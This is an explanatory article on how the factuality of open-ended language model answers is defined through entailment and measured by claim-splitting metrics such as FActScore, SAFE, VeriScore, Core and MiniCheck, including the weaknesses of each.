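# Defining factuality of open-ended language model answers through entailment and reference knowledge

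## What it means for an open-ended answer to be correct

When a question has one short answer, a grader can check a language model's response against an answer key. An open-ended request, such as one for a biography, has many good responses, all worded differently, so the grader has no fixed wording to compare them with. One family of definitions handles this with entailment, a relation from logic. Under these definitions, an answer is correct when a trusted body of text *entails* it, meaning, roughly, that the answer has to be true if the text is. The guarantees differ widely between definitions, and some are statistical, but all the definitions rely on entailment, and people do not fully agree on what entailment is.

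Matching words can't reliably show whether an answer is correct, even for a simple factual question. The fullest answer to "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" is Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky. "Kentucky" is also correct, and so are "a farm in Hodgenville" and a paragraph on Lincoln's childhood that mentions the farm in passing. The traditional test, exact match, accepts an answer only if it appears on a stored list, ignoring differences in capitalization, punctuation and articles, but nobody can list every correct answer. When Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, regraded answers to 301 questions by hand, the score of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, rose from 12.6% under exact match to 71.4%. For a question asking for a former name of Beijing, exact match had rejected the correct answer "Jicheng"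 because the list had "Peking".

Exact match also rejects correct answers from newer models. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that it rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser rule that accepts any answer containing a listed one cut the rejections to 19 but accepted two wrong answers. A grader needs to compare what the answer asserts, and spelling is a poor guide to that.

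### Entailment, strict and ordinary

The strict notion of entailment uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) defines one statement as entailing another if, with the meanings of the words fixed, the second is true in every possible world where the first is true. For example, "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight". This inference fails in formal logic, which is stricter and requires it to hold under any reinterpretation of "thin" and "overweight".

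Most work on language models builds on a looser definition of entailment. In 2005 PASCAL, a European research network, ran a competition in which programs had to decide whether one short text followed from another. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini held that a text T entails a hypothesis H if the meaning of H can be inferred from T, "as would typically be interpreted by people". In its call for the second competition, PASCAL asked whether a human reading T would infer that H is "most likely true", so very probable inferences counted. For example, one text described a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo. The organisers accepted "died in 1993" as entailed, though they granted that he could in theory have died of his wounds in 1994.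 *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* describes this kind of approach as "entailment by democracy", and as reasonable for studying how people use language.

Two annotators agreed on roughly 80% of the 2005 pairs. The organisers discarded the rest, then another 13% that looked controversial, so about a third of the original examples never reached the test. High agreement on the remaining pairs is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the cases an actual grader will meet. Recent instructions to annotators are stricter. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) asks for hypotheses that are "definitely true given the premise", and *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), which covers Hebrew, warns that "sounds likely" is not entailment. Under that rule the cardinal's year of death arguably no longer follows, so the same answer, checked against the same source, can pass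 in one study and fail in another.

Entailment, written here as ⇒, runs from the more specific statement to the less specific one. "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" ⇒ "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", but not the reverse. MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, treat this as a subset relation. Crows are a subset of birds, and the worlds in which the Hodgenville sentence holds are a subset of those in which the Kentucky sentence holds. Natural logic is a way of reasoning about sentences without first translating them into formulas. One of its rules is that deleting a modifier usually weakens a statement, as when "a red car" becomes "a car". Negation reverses the rule. "No fish talk" ⇒ "No carp talk", so the more general statement is the stronger one. A method that shortens answers to make them safer can therefore turn a true statement into a false one. "George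 Harrison released no solo album before November 1968" is true, but "George Harrison released no solo album" is false.

Even simple inferences draw on knowledge that neither text contains. "Hodgenville, Kentucky" entails "the United States" only for a reader who knows that Kentucky is a US state, which is, strictly, a further premise. The 2005 definition covered such premises by assuming "common background knowledge", but did not say how far that knowledge extends. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a harder case. A source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, which some readers won't know.

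### Entailed, contradicted or neither

A text can entail a claim, contradict it (entail its negation), or do neither, which researchers usually call *neutral*. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected about 570,000 sentence pairs for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed people a photo caption and asked for one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

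Saying that two sentences contradict each other assumes that they describe the same thing. A sentence reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific conflicts with one reporting that a boat sank in the Atlantic only if both are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues kept the subject fixed by using captions of the same photo for each pair. Their annotators still agreed least on neutral pairs, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.60, against 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) attributes this to the neutral category itself, which includes both claims unrelated to the text and claims that are merely more specific than it. Good answers often contain the more specific kind. For example, if the text mentions only Kentucky, the answer "Hodgenville, Kentucky" is neutral even though it is correct.

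A short biography can illustrate all three labels. Rashkin and colleagues use a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's dates (25 February 1943 to 29 November 2001), describes him as an English musician and the lead guitarist of the Beatles, and names his debut solo album, "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. Suppose a model is asked for a biography of Harrison and answers, "George Harrison, lead guitarist of the Beatles, was born in Liverpool. He was 25 when his first solo album came out, and he died in 2002."

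| Claim in the answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles | Entailed | The paragraph states it |
| He was 25 when his first solo album came out | Entailed | It follows from his birth date and the release date |
| He was born in Liverpool | Neither | The paragraph gives no birthplace |
| He died in 2002 | Contradicted | The paragraph gives 2001, and a person dies once |

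Changing Liverpool to Manchester makes the claim false, but its label is still "neither". Calling a claim *unsupported* means only that the text does not entail it.

### "The reference entails the answer"

All these definitions count an answer y as correct when a reference y* entails it, written y* ⇒ y. The *reference* is the text or body of knowledge against which someone judges the answer. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) states the definition in these symbols, as a step towards treating an answer as the set of all statements that entail it. The formula doesn't specify what unit it applies to, what the reference is or who judges.

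Correctness can be judged for the whole answer or for each claim. Judged as a whole, the Harrison biography fails, because a text entails a conjunction only if it entails every part. FActScore counts supported claims instead, so the biography scores two out of four. Either way, a claim's missing context has to be restored before it can be judged. "He was 25" can't be checked until the reader knows that "he" is Harrison and that the sentence refers to his age when the album was released. Rashkin and colleagues compare this completed statement, the *explicature*, with the source.

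The reference can be a single document, but Mohri and Hashimoto also allow the Wikipedia pages on a topic, or even "all facts accessible via Google". The choice of reference can matter more than the quality of the grader. Feng and colleagues examined 26 answers that were marked wrong based on a benchmark's stored lists but that their own annotators found correct. Language models gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 when grading from the lists alone, and 0.65 to 0.78 when given retrieved facts. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared three judging models whose prices differed more than tenfold. The worst model with the source text reached a balanced accuracy of 0.775, while the best model without it reached 0.587, where 0.5 is chance.

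Mohri and Hashimoto accept domain experts, crowd workers or an automated fact checker as the judge. Their mathematics works for any of these, provided that an empty answer always counts as entailed. As a result, "correct" means correct according to whichever judge the user picked, using that judge's standards for what is likely enough and what everybody knows.

A correct answer can still be useless. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* points out that Virginia, the United States and Earth are all correct answers to the question of where George Washington was born, but only Virginia is very useful. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, call an answer trivial if one could produce it from the question with the name blanked out. "Earth" is trivial in this sense because it fits any question about a birthplace. *Linguistic Generalizations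 are not Rules* (2025) objects more broadly that entailment labels ignore context and what the speaker is trying to do. People find meaning in "If it snows, it snows", even though in logic every reference entails it and it conveys no information. The objection seems right, and it is a reason not to treat entailment as the only measure of quality, but entailment can still test whether an answer claims too much.

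### Faithful to a source, or true

When the reference is a single document, the definition measures *faithfulness*, which is whether an answer keeps to its source. *Factuality* in the stricter sense is truth about the world, and an answer can have either without the other. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how much the two differ. They used 500 BBC articles, each with one-sentence summaries by four systems and the journalist's own introductory sentence. Annotators marked every word in these sentences that the article did not support. They distinguished *intrinsic* hallucinations, which misrepresent information in the article, from *extrinsic* ones, which add information from outside it.

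Unsupported material appeared in 76.9% of the journalists' own sentences, because journalists draw on background knowledge. An article might mention Barack Obama and the office of the President without connecting the two, and the journalist writes "President Obama". Maynez and colleagues presumed these sentences true without checking them, but they checked the machine summaries using Wikipedia and Google and found more than 90% of the extrinsic additions to be wrong. Lack of support was thus a strong sign of error in the machine summaries but hardly a sign of error in the journalists' sentences. The systems date from 2020 or before, so the 90% figure should not be applied to current models. How strongly lack of support indicates error should still depend on the author, and also on the reference's coverage, since a reference that contains less will leave more true claims unsupported.

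An automatic entailment score in the same study correlated at 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness but at only 0.26 with judgements of factuality, about what one would expect from a test that uses only the article. A system can also pass the test every time by copying the article's first sentence.

A claim can also be supported but false, when the source is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues accept this. Under their standard, "attributable to identified sources", a statement s passes if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s", where P is the part of the source that the system offers as evidence. They do not judge factuality, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate measure. If an encyclopedia has the wrong birth year, an answer that repeats it is still attributable. *Factuality*, a set of university lecture slides (O'Connor, 2025),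 treats the factuality of generated text in general as relative to some body of knowledge. The more complete and accurate the reference, the more closely faithfulness to it matches truth.

### What happens when the reference grows

Under strict entailment, a larger reference is better in one respect: adding text can move a claim out of "neither", but it cannot take away support that the claim already had. If y* ⇒ y, then y* with any further text added still entails y, because the added text can only narrow the set of possible worlds in which the reference is true, and y was already true in all of them. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*. (MacCartney and Manning use the word for the way a phrase such as "no fish" preserves or flips the direction of entailment.) However, a reference that contradicts itself is true in no possible world, so it strictly entails every claim.

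The typical reader's entailment is not monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn an inference. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives the example of a group of people sitting around a rectangular table. It is plausible that they are having a work meeting, until one learns that they are toddlers. The guess was never strictly entailed, but a rule that accepts "most likely true" allows inferences of the same kind. A later report that the cardinal had died in hospital in January 1994 would overturn an inference that the 2005 organisers marked as true, and it would then be reasonable to withdraw support.

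Automated judges also change their verdicts for bad reasons. Kumar and colleagues had language models look for errors in answers while giving them the source. Burying the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall, the share of real errors that the judge found, by 2 to 5 points. In news summarisation, access to the article raised precision, the share of the judge's complaints that pointed at a real error. Adding a reference summary beside the article wiped out 82% of that gain, even though the summary was correct. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source.

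## FActScore and its successors: counting the claims a source supports

Most tests of long answers split the answer into claims, check each one and report the share that a reference supports. With *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern that later tests follow. They split sentences into smaller claims because ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. They chose biographies because these contain specific facts that people seldom dispute, and Wikipedia as the reference because it covers many people reasonably well.

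### FActScore step by step

Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the obscure. They gave each model the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by a name, and set aside any refusals. InstructGPT broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then marked each claim as irrelevant to the prompt, supported by English Wikipedia, or not supported. Pairs of annotators who labelled the same biographies agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the model. Annotation cost about $4 per biography.

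For an answer y and a reference y*, the score is

f(y) = (claims in y that y* supports) ÷ (all claims in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answered. The Harrison biography, with two supported claims out of four, gets 0.5. Min and colleagues name three assumptions behind the formula: nobody would dispute whether the reference supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the reference neither contradicts nor repeats itself. Equal weight is easy to doubt. Getting the year of Harrison's death wrong costs no more than getting a minor song title wrong.

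Two details of the counting affect the results more than one might expect. The average leaves out refusals, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. The published label shares imply that irrelevant claims stay in the denominator. The last two columns below use those shares to recalculate the 2023 scores under other rules.

| System | Prompts answered | Claims per biography | FActScore | If refusals scored zero | If irrelevant claims dropped out |
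|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | 42.3% | about 49% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% | 50.0% | about 65% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% | 64.9% | about 85% |

Dropping irrelevant claims raises scores most for PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. The three systems rank in the same order under every rule, but the gaps between them vary. Min and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known, and that all three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography.

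The label "not supported" covered several kinds of failure. In a sample of 30 such claims from PerplexityAI, 43% each contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence. For another 23%, the annotators had read the whole page and found no mention of something that should be there if it were true, such as Julia Faye's appearance in the 1934 film "Cleopatra". Min and colleagues class these as contradictions too, but strictly the page neither entails nor contradicts them. An omission is reasonable evidence against a claim about an actor's major films, but weaker evidence against another claim in the sample, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has given money to charity.

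### Automatic versions

To score more models, Min and colleagues replaced the annotators with software. InstructGPT splits each biography into claims, a search program fetches Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a judging model uses the passages to label the claim true or false. Without passages, ChatGPT as the judge gave InstructGPT's biographies a score of 82.1%, compared with 42.5% from human annotators. With passages, it gave them 47.6%.

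The paper reports an error below two percentage points, but no single judge achieved that for all three systems. A judge built on LLaMA, an open model, was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT as judge was off by only 0.8 for PerplexityAI. These are errors in the overall score, where wrongly accepted claims and wrongly rejected ones cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so they added up.

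Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the procedure with open models, using Olmo to split biographies into claims and Gemma to judge them. They rescored existing biographies by ten models and got the same ranking as the ChatGPT-judged version, with a correlation above 0.99. The scores were much lower, however. GPT-4 got 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% from the two original estimators.

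The splitting probably explains much of the drop. When Gemma judged claims that people had corrected, ChatGPT scored 60.0%, close to the human score of 58.3%. With claims split by Olmo, and a different set of people, ChatGPT scored 46.5%, compared with 71.6% in the original version judged by ChatGPT. FActScore seems dependable for ranking models under a fixed set-up, but a percentage means little without knowing which models did the splitting and judging.

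### SAFE and F1@K

FActScore measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that the reference supports, but not how much the answer covers. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small open models from 2023, both scored around 40%, although Alpaca's biographies made 17 claims on average and Vicuna's made 46. Min and colleagues describe an accurate biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the succession but not how she regained it.

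In 2024 Wei and colleagues tried to reward coverage as well. They released LongFact, a set of prompts GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics, and SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE splits an answer into claims with a lightly edited version of FActScore's prompt, then searches Google instead of Wikipedia. Before searching, it replaces vague references such as "he", which a search engine can't resolve, and uses a model to discard claims that aren't relevant to the question.

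SAFE's relevance check works poorly. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that the check removed 11% of 211 claims, and that 58% of the removed claims were relevant. In one case the question was about beautifully decorated castles, and SAFE removed the construction dates of a castle that the answer gave as an example.

SAFE's score is F1@K, where K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. For an answer with N claims, S of them supported,

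precision P = S/N, recall R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

and the score is zero if S is zero. With K = 20, four answers would score as follows.

| Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 20 of 40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 28 of 40 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

An answer with 7 of 10 claims supported and one with 28 of 40 are equally precise, but the longer one scores far higher, which is the purpose of the measure. However, an answer with twenty unsupported claims can also outscore one with none.

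F1@K rewards guessing. Until an answer reaches K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S/(N + K), so one more claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the answer with 7 of 10 claims supported, any guess with a better than 23% chance would raise the expected score. Under FActScore, the same guess would need a better than 70% chance, the answer's current precision. Once an answer has K supported claims, F1@K also requires a chance higher than the current precision.

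Scores therefore depend heavily on K. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on LongFact with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64, which implies about 39 supported claims per answer. *FactAlign* (2024) uses K = 100. Like SAFE, it also adds a request for as many details and examples as possible to every prompt, so the prompt at least indicates that a long answer is wanted.

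Recall normally means the share of required facts that an answer contains, but F1@K has no list of required facts. Any answer with at least K supported claims gets full recall, so a long enough biography of Mary I could get full recall without explaining how she became queen.

### VeriScore

SAFE and FActScore both try to check everything in an answer, including opinions, advice and figures of speech. For example, SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" from a personal narrative as a claim to look up. Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place or relation a reader needs to identify it. The extracting model reads each sentence with its neighbours and the question, if there is one, so it can fill in names without a separate rewriting step. Three annotators preferred SAFE's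 list of claims to VeriScore's in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

The filter works as intended, with GPT-4's biographies yielding about two verifiable claims per sentence and its short stories almost none (0.03). VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and a model judges the claim from the titles and snippets of up to ten results. The claim passes if the results support every part of it and contradict none.

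Song and colleagues had people do this last step for 320 claims. The search results supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. The researchers then checked 15 of the inconclusive claims further. Two were too vague to check, and reading the full web page confirmed one. For the other twelve, more searching found only one weak contradiction. One claim in a related sample was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no snippet mentioned both the animals and the period. A low VeriScore may therefore reflect gaps in the search results as much as errors by the model.

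VeriScore keeps F1@K but sets K separately for each type of prompt, as the median number of claims across all the models compared. In 2024, K was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. GPT-4o ranked first of 16 models with an average score of 66.5, ranging from 86.7 on LongFact to 51.5 on the conversations. Answer length still had a large effect on scores. A version of GPT-3.5 that wrote about 16 sentences per answer averaged 56.0, while a later version that wrote about 9 averaged 43.5. Song and colleagues attributed the later version's low score to its shorter answers.

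Because K comes from the models under comparison, adding wordier models raises K and can lower the other models' scores even though their answers haven't changed. Later users also don't all set K the same way. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of *supported* claims, which normally gives a lower K. Two VeriScores are comparable only if they use the same K and the same judging model.

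Cost has limited the method too. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 prompting commercial models to score 400 of GPT-4o's answers, so they trained smaller open models to do the same work. *VeriFastScore* (2025) aims to make VeriScore faster.

### How the splitting changes the score

The number of claims in a text depends on how it is split. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, ran several splitters on the same six test sets. FActScore's prompt produced 22.9 claims per input on average, VeriScore's 8.3, and DyDecomp, a system that learns when to split, 1.7. With the same splitting model and judge, verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 69.6% using VeriScore's prompt and 64.3% using FActScore's. In the sentence-level tests, a text passed only if all its claims did, so every extra claim was another chance for the judge to reject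 a good text by mistake.

According to Magomere and colleagues, when a sentence is split into claims, each claim should follow from the sentence, be checkable, make sense alone and be of a size that suits the judge. Together, the claims should cover everything checkable in the sentence. The first requirement is that the answer entails each claim, so a claim-counting score depends on two entailment judgements per claim: whether the answer asserts it and whether the reference supports it.

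Grading by sentence instead of by claim can change a factuality score by more than the difference between good and mediocre models. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, graded biographies both ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 72.3% of claims right but only 46.2% of sentences, and GPT-4o got 79.2% and 53.2%. The two scores aren't perfectly comparable, because they left out subjective claims but kept sentences containing them. Still, most of the drop is what one would expect when one wrong claim can make a whole sentence wrong. With about five claims per sentence and errors scattered at random, only around 20% of Gemini's sentences would have been entirely right, so its errors probably cluster in the same sentences.

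Splitting can also cut a claim off from its context. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, split a sentence about Albert Einstein and got "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", where the pronoun needs replacing with a name, as it does in "He was 25" from the Harrison biography. FActScore leaves such pronouns in place, which does little harm when the judge looks only at the person's own Wikipedia article, but a web search would fail without the name. Adding the missing context, called *decontextualization*, is now routine, and recent models do it well. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. All but one were faithful to the answer, 397 made sense alone, and only three claims were missing. This is reassuring for the kinds of text they sampled, which were biographies and factual summaries about mountains, nerves, chemical elements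 and scientific laws.

Arguments and explanations are harder to split into separate claims. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's win at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A reference may support the win and the reputation without supporting the link between them, which is the sentence's main point. Claims from GPT-4's answers to "explain it simply" questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's biographies. Song and colleagues expect long claims of this kind to be inconclusive more often.

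### Repeated and trivial claims

Splitting a sentence too finely produces redundant claims. From one sentence about Longwood House, SAFE extracted four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Each claim after the first entails the one before it. If a reference confirms only that the house is a Napoleonic museum, the sentence still scores two out of four, and one of those two points is for the claim that the house is a place.

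Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Core* that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats ten times that he is human gets a perfect FActScore. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text can easily score above 80% without conveying any real knowledge. F1@K doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, because every supported repetition also counts towards K.

Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before anyone checks them. It selects the set with the greatest total weight such that no selected claim entails another, and at least a chosen share of them follow from the text they came from. The weight of a claim c is

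w(c) = −log P(c | H)

where H is a list of statements true of almost anyone in the domain, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous", and a language model trained on graded entailment estimates the probability. An obvious claim has a probability near 1 and so a weight near 0. A surprising claim weighs more, and Core prefers it to the weaker claims that it entails. Of the four claims about Longwood House, it should keep only the last.

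Core can also stop a model from earning credit by asserting contradictory claims. Suppose an answer asserts that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails. One of these must be right, so ordinary counting gives 50%. If the extracted claims also include the conjunction, that the coin landed both heads and tails, Core keeps it because it is impossible and therefore more surprising than the two claims taken separately. The answer then scores zero. In tests on biographies, padding with trivial or repeated material raised ordinary scores but not scores computed after Core's filtering.

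The drawback is the loss of partial credit. If Longwood House is a Napoleonic museum but no source ranks it among the world's best, the sentence now scores zero out of one. That seems right for a model that pads its answers, but harsh for one that got most of a detailed sentence right.

### Two proposals from 2026

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) is designed to keep details attached to a claim and still give partial credit. The paper's example is a sentence giving France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, not counting its overseas departments. VeriScore treats this as one claim, so if the year is wrong, the whole claim fails. RefChecker, which breaks text into triples of subject, relation and object, produces awkward fragments such as "France's population of 64.5 million, recorded in, 2026". TriQua extracts one core triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and attaches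 the year and the exclusion as *qualifiers*. The judge sees the triple and its qualifiers together and marks which parts are wrong. Each part counts as one unit, so a wrong year leaves a score of two out of three. Repeated units are counted only once.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods with human FActScore labels for 157 of ChatGPT's biographies. With their main judging model, TriQua's scores were off by an average of 0.082 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.085 for RefChecker and 0.090 for VeriScore. TriQua had the smallest average error with all five judging models they tried, but the margins are small. The human labels also count small claims, which favours methods that do the same.

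Partial credit can also misrepresent what an answer asserts. Suppose the reference gives France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, and the answer gives that figure for 1990. TriQua can still count "France has a population of 64.5 million" as supported, though the answer never asserted this about 2026 and the reference does not entail its claim about 1990.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead splits sentences as little as possible. It first drops sentences with nothing to check. In each remaining sentence, it finds the entities and links those that the sentence explicitly connects, as "discovered" links a scientist to a discovery. If all the entities are connected and no two are more than three links apart, the judge rules on the whole sentence. Otherwise, it rules on each link separately, using the full sentence as context. The sentence counts as refuted if any link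 is refuted, and as supported if the evidence supports every link. If links remain undecided, the method rewrites them as fuller claims and searches again.

To test this, Wang and colleagues matched existing human verdicts on claims to the sentences they came from, producing 5,020 labelled sentences from 380 answers. On these and two specialist test sets, ElementCheck had the best average score, after adjusting for coverage, with each of five groups of judging models. It avoids much of the damage that careless splitting causes. But it gives its final verdict on the whole sentence, so a sentence with four good claims and one bad one fails. Min and colleagues split sentences into claims because of this problem.

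## MiniCheck and other judges of entailment

However a method splits an answer, a judge must decide whether the reference supports each piece. Human annotators do this by reading the reference, and researchers usually treat their labels as the standard. A large language model can do it when prompted with the reference, the claim and a question such as "True or False?". A much smaller model can do it after training on texts and claims with known labels. Small models are attractive mainly because they cost less to run. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) counts 130 to 205 checks for one FActScore biography, because the judge compares each of its 26 to 41 claims with five passages. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, checking an answer with GPT-4 can easily cost more than ten times as much as producing it.

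### How MiniCheck works

MiniCheck takes a document and a claim, usually one sentence, and returns a score from 0 to 1. A claim that scores above 0.5 counts as supported. MiniCheck labels both contradicted and neutral claims "unsupported", so the output doesn't show whether the document refutes a claim or just omits it. With several documents, a claim counts as supported if any one of them supports it. A claim that needs one fact from each of two documents should therefore fail, unless the user joins the documents into a single text.

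Earlier small judges often missed parts of a claim and did poorly when the evidence was spread over several sentences. Tang and colleagues give the example of a model's summary of an interview about airlines. The summary says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the interview, the expert says "I understand" about weather and disagrees only about labour. The interview therefore doesn't support one of the summary sentence's four claims, although it covers the same topic in much the same words.

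Few training examples of this kind existed, so Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 write them. In one procedure, GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only together, and then a document that includes all the sentences. For example, if the fact were that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out, one sentence could give his date of birth and the other the album's release date. GPT-4 then writes another document without one of those sentences and checks that the fact no longer follows. The model is trained on the same claim paired with two similar documents and opposite labels, which teaches it to look for every fact the claim needs. In a related procedure, GPT-4 summarises a passage from a real document in one sentence, and the researchers delete the passage's sentences one at a time to see which facts in the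 summary still follow.

This produced about 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, an older entailment dataset, choosing ones that earlier models had got wrong. They then trained Flan-T5, a model with 770 million parameters, on the combined data. Because GPT-4 also checked labels, MiniCheck partly learned GPT-4's standard of entailment.

Running MiniCheck on a test set of 13,000 claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4, and the two were almost equally accurate. Splitting the claims further before judging them made little difference to GPT-4's score and slightly lowered MiniCheck's, so a judge may not need small claims to be accurate.

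### LLM-AggreFact

Tang and colleagues tested judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of existing datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. It now combines 11 datasets, including news summaries, meeting summaries, search engines' answers and Wikipedia sentences with their citations. The score on each dataset is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that the judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The overall score is a plain average over the datasets, so the smallest, with 358 test claims, counts as much as the largest, with 16,371.

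In 2024, MiniCheck scored 74.7 and GPT-4 scored 75.3 on the ten datasets the test then had. Bespoke Labs reports on its own page, *Bespoke MiniCheck*, that its later version with 7 billion parameters scored 77.4. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that by November 2026 the top five published scores ranged from 78.5 to 79.5. All five belonged to "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The highest-scoring model, nimble-v4-max, also comes from Bespoke Labs and has 27 billion parameters. The original MiniCheck scored about five points lower and is a small fraction of the size.

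Combining several judges brings limited gains. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, which queries up to three models and counts evidence against a claim only if two of them agree. It scored 79.5, level with the leader. It beat its two cheaper models by about two points each, but on a sample of 2,992 claims it was statistically tied with its most expensive model used alone.

The verdicts of prompted judges also depend on details that should not matter, such as the order of the evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 of 300 claims correctly. A vote over five runs, with the evidence passages in different orders, raised this to 196. The vote changed whether the model was right on 8% of the claims. A more elaborate "Tribunal", in which the same model played several roles, judged only 164 correctly.

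### MiniCheck on biographies

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares judges on the kind of text that FActScore uses. The researchers needed a cheap judge to filter unsupported claims out of training text and to score the models they were training to write more accurate answers. They tested candidates on about 3,000 claims from biographies of 100 people, which Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled. MiniCheck agreed with the annotators on 83.10% of claims, GPT-4o on 84.31% and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 75.4%. Accepting every claim would have given 57.4% agreement. MiniCheck was therefore a sensible choice, although it disagreed with the annotators on about one claim in six.

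The researchers were concerned that the "gold" documents used to score answers, which were Wikipedia pages, may omit true facts that a model learned elsewhere. A better judge would not solve this problem.

Their other reservation is that the judge sometimes rejects claims that the page supports, especially vague ones and ones that require reasoning. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, MiniCheck accepted a claim that his major works include "Lehrbuch der Geologie", but rejected "Raumer published books". Anyone who knows that a *Lehrbuch* is a textbook can infer the second claim from the first. Vague claims should be the easiest to support, but if the judge wrongly rejects them, a model could lose credit for replacing a detail it might get wrong with a safer, more general claim.

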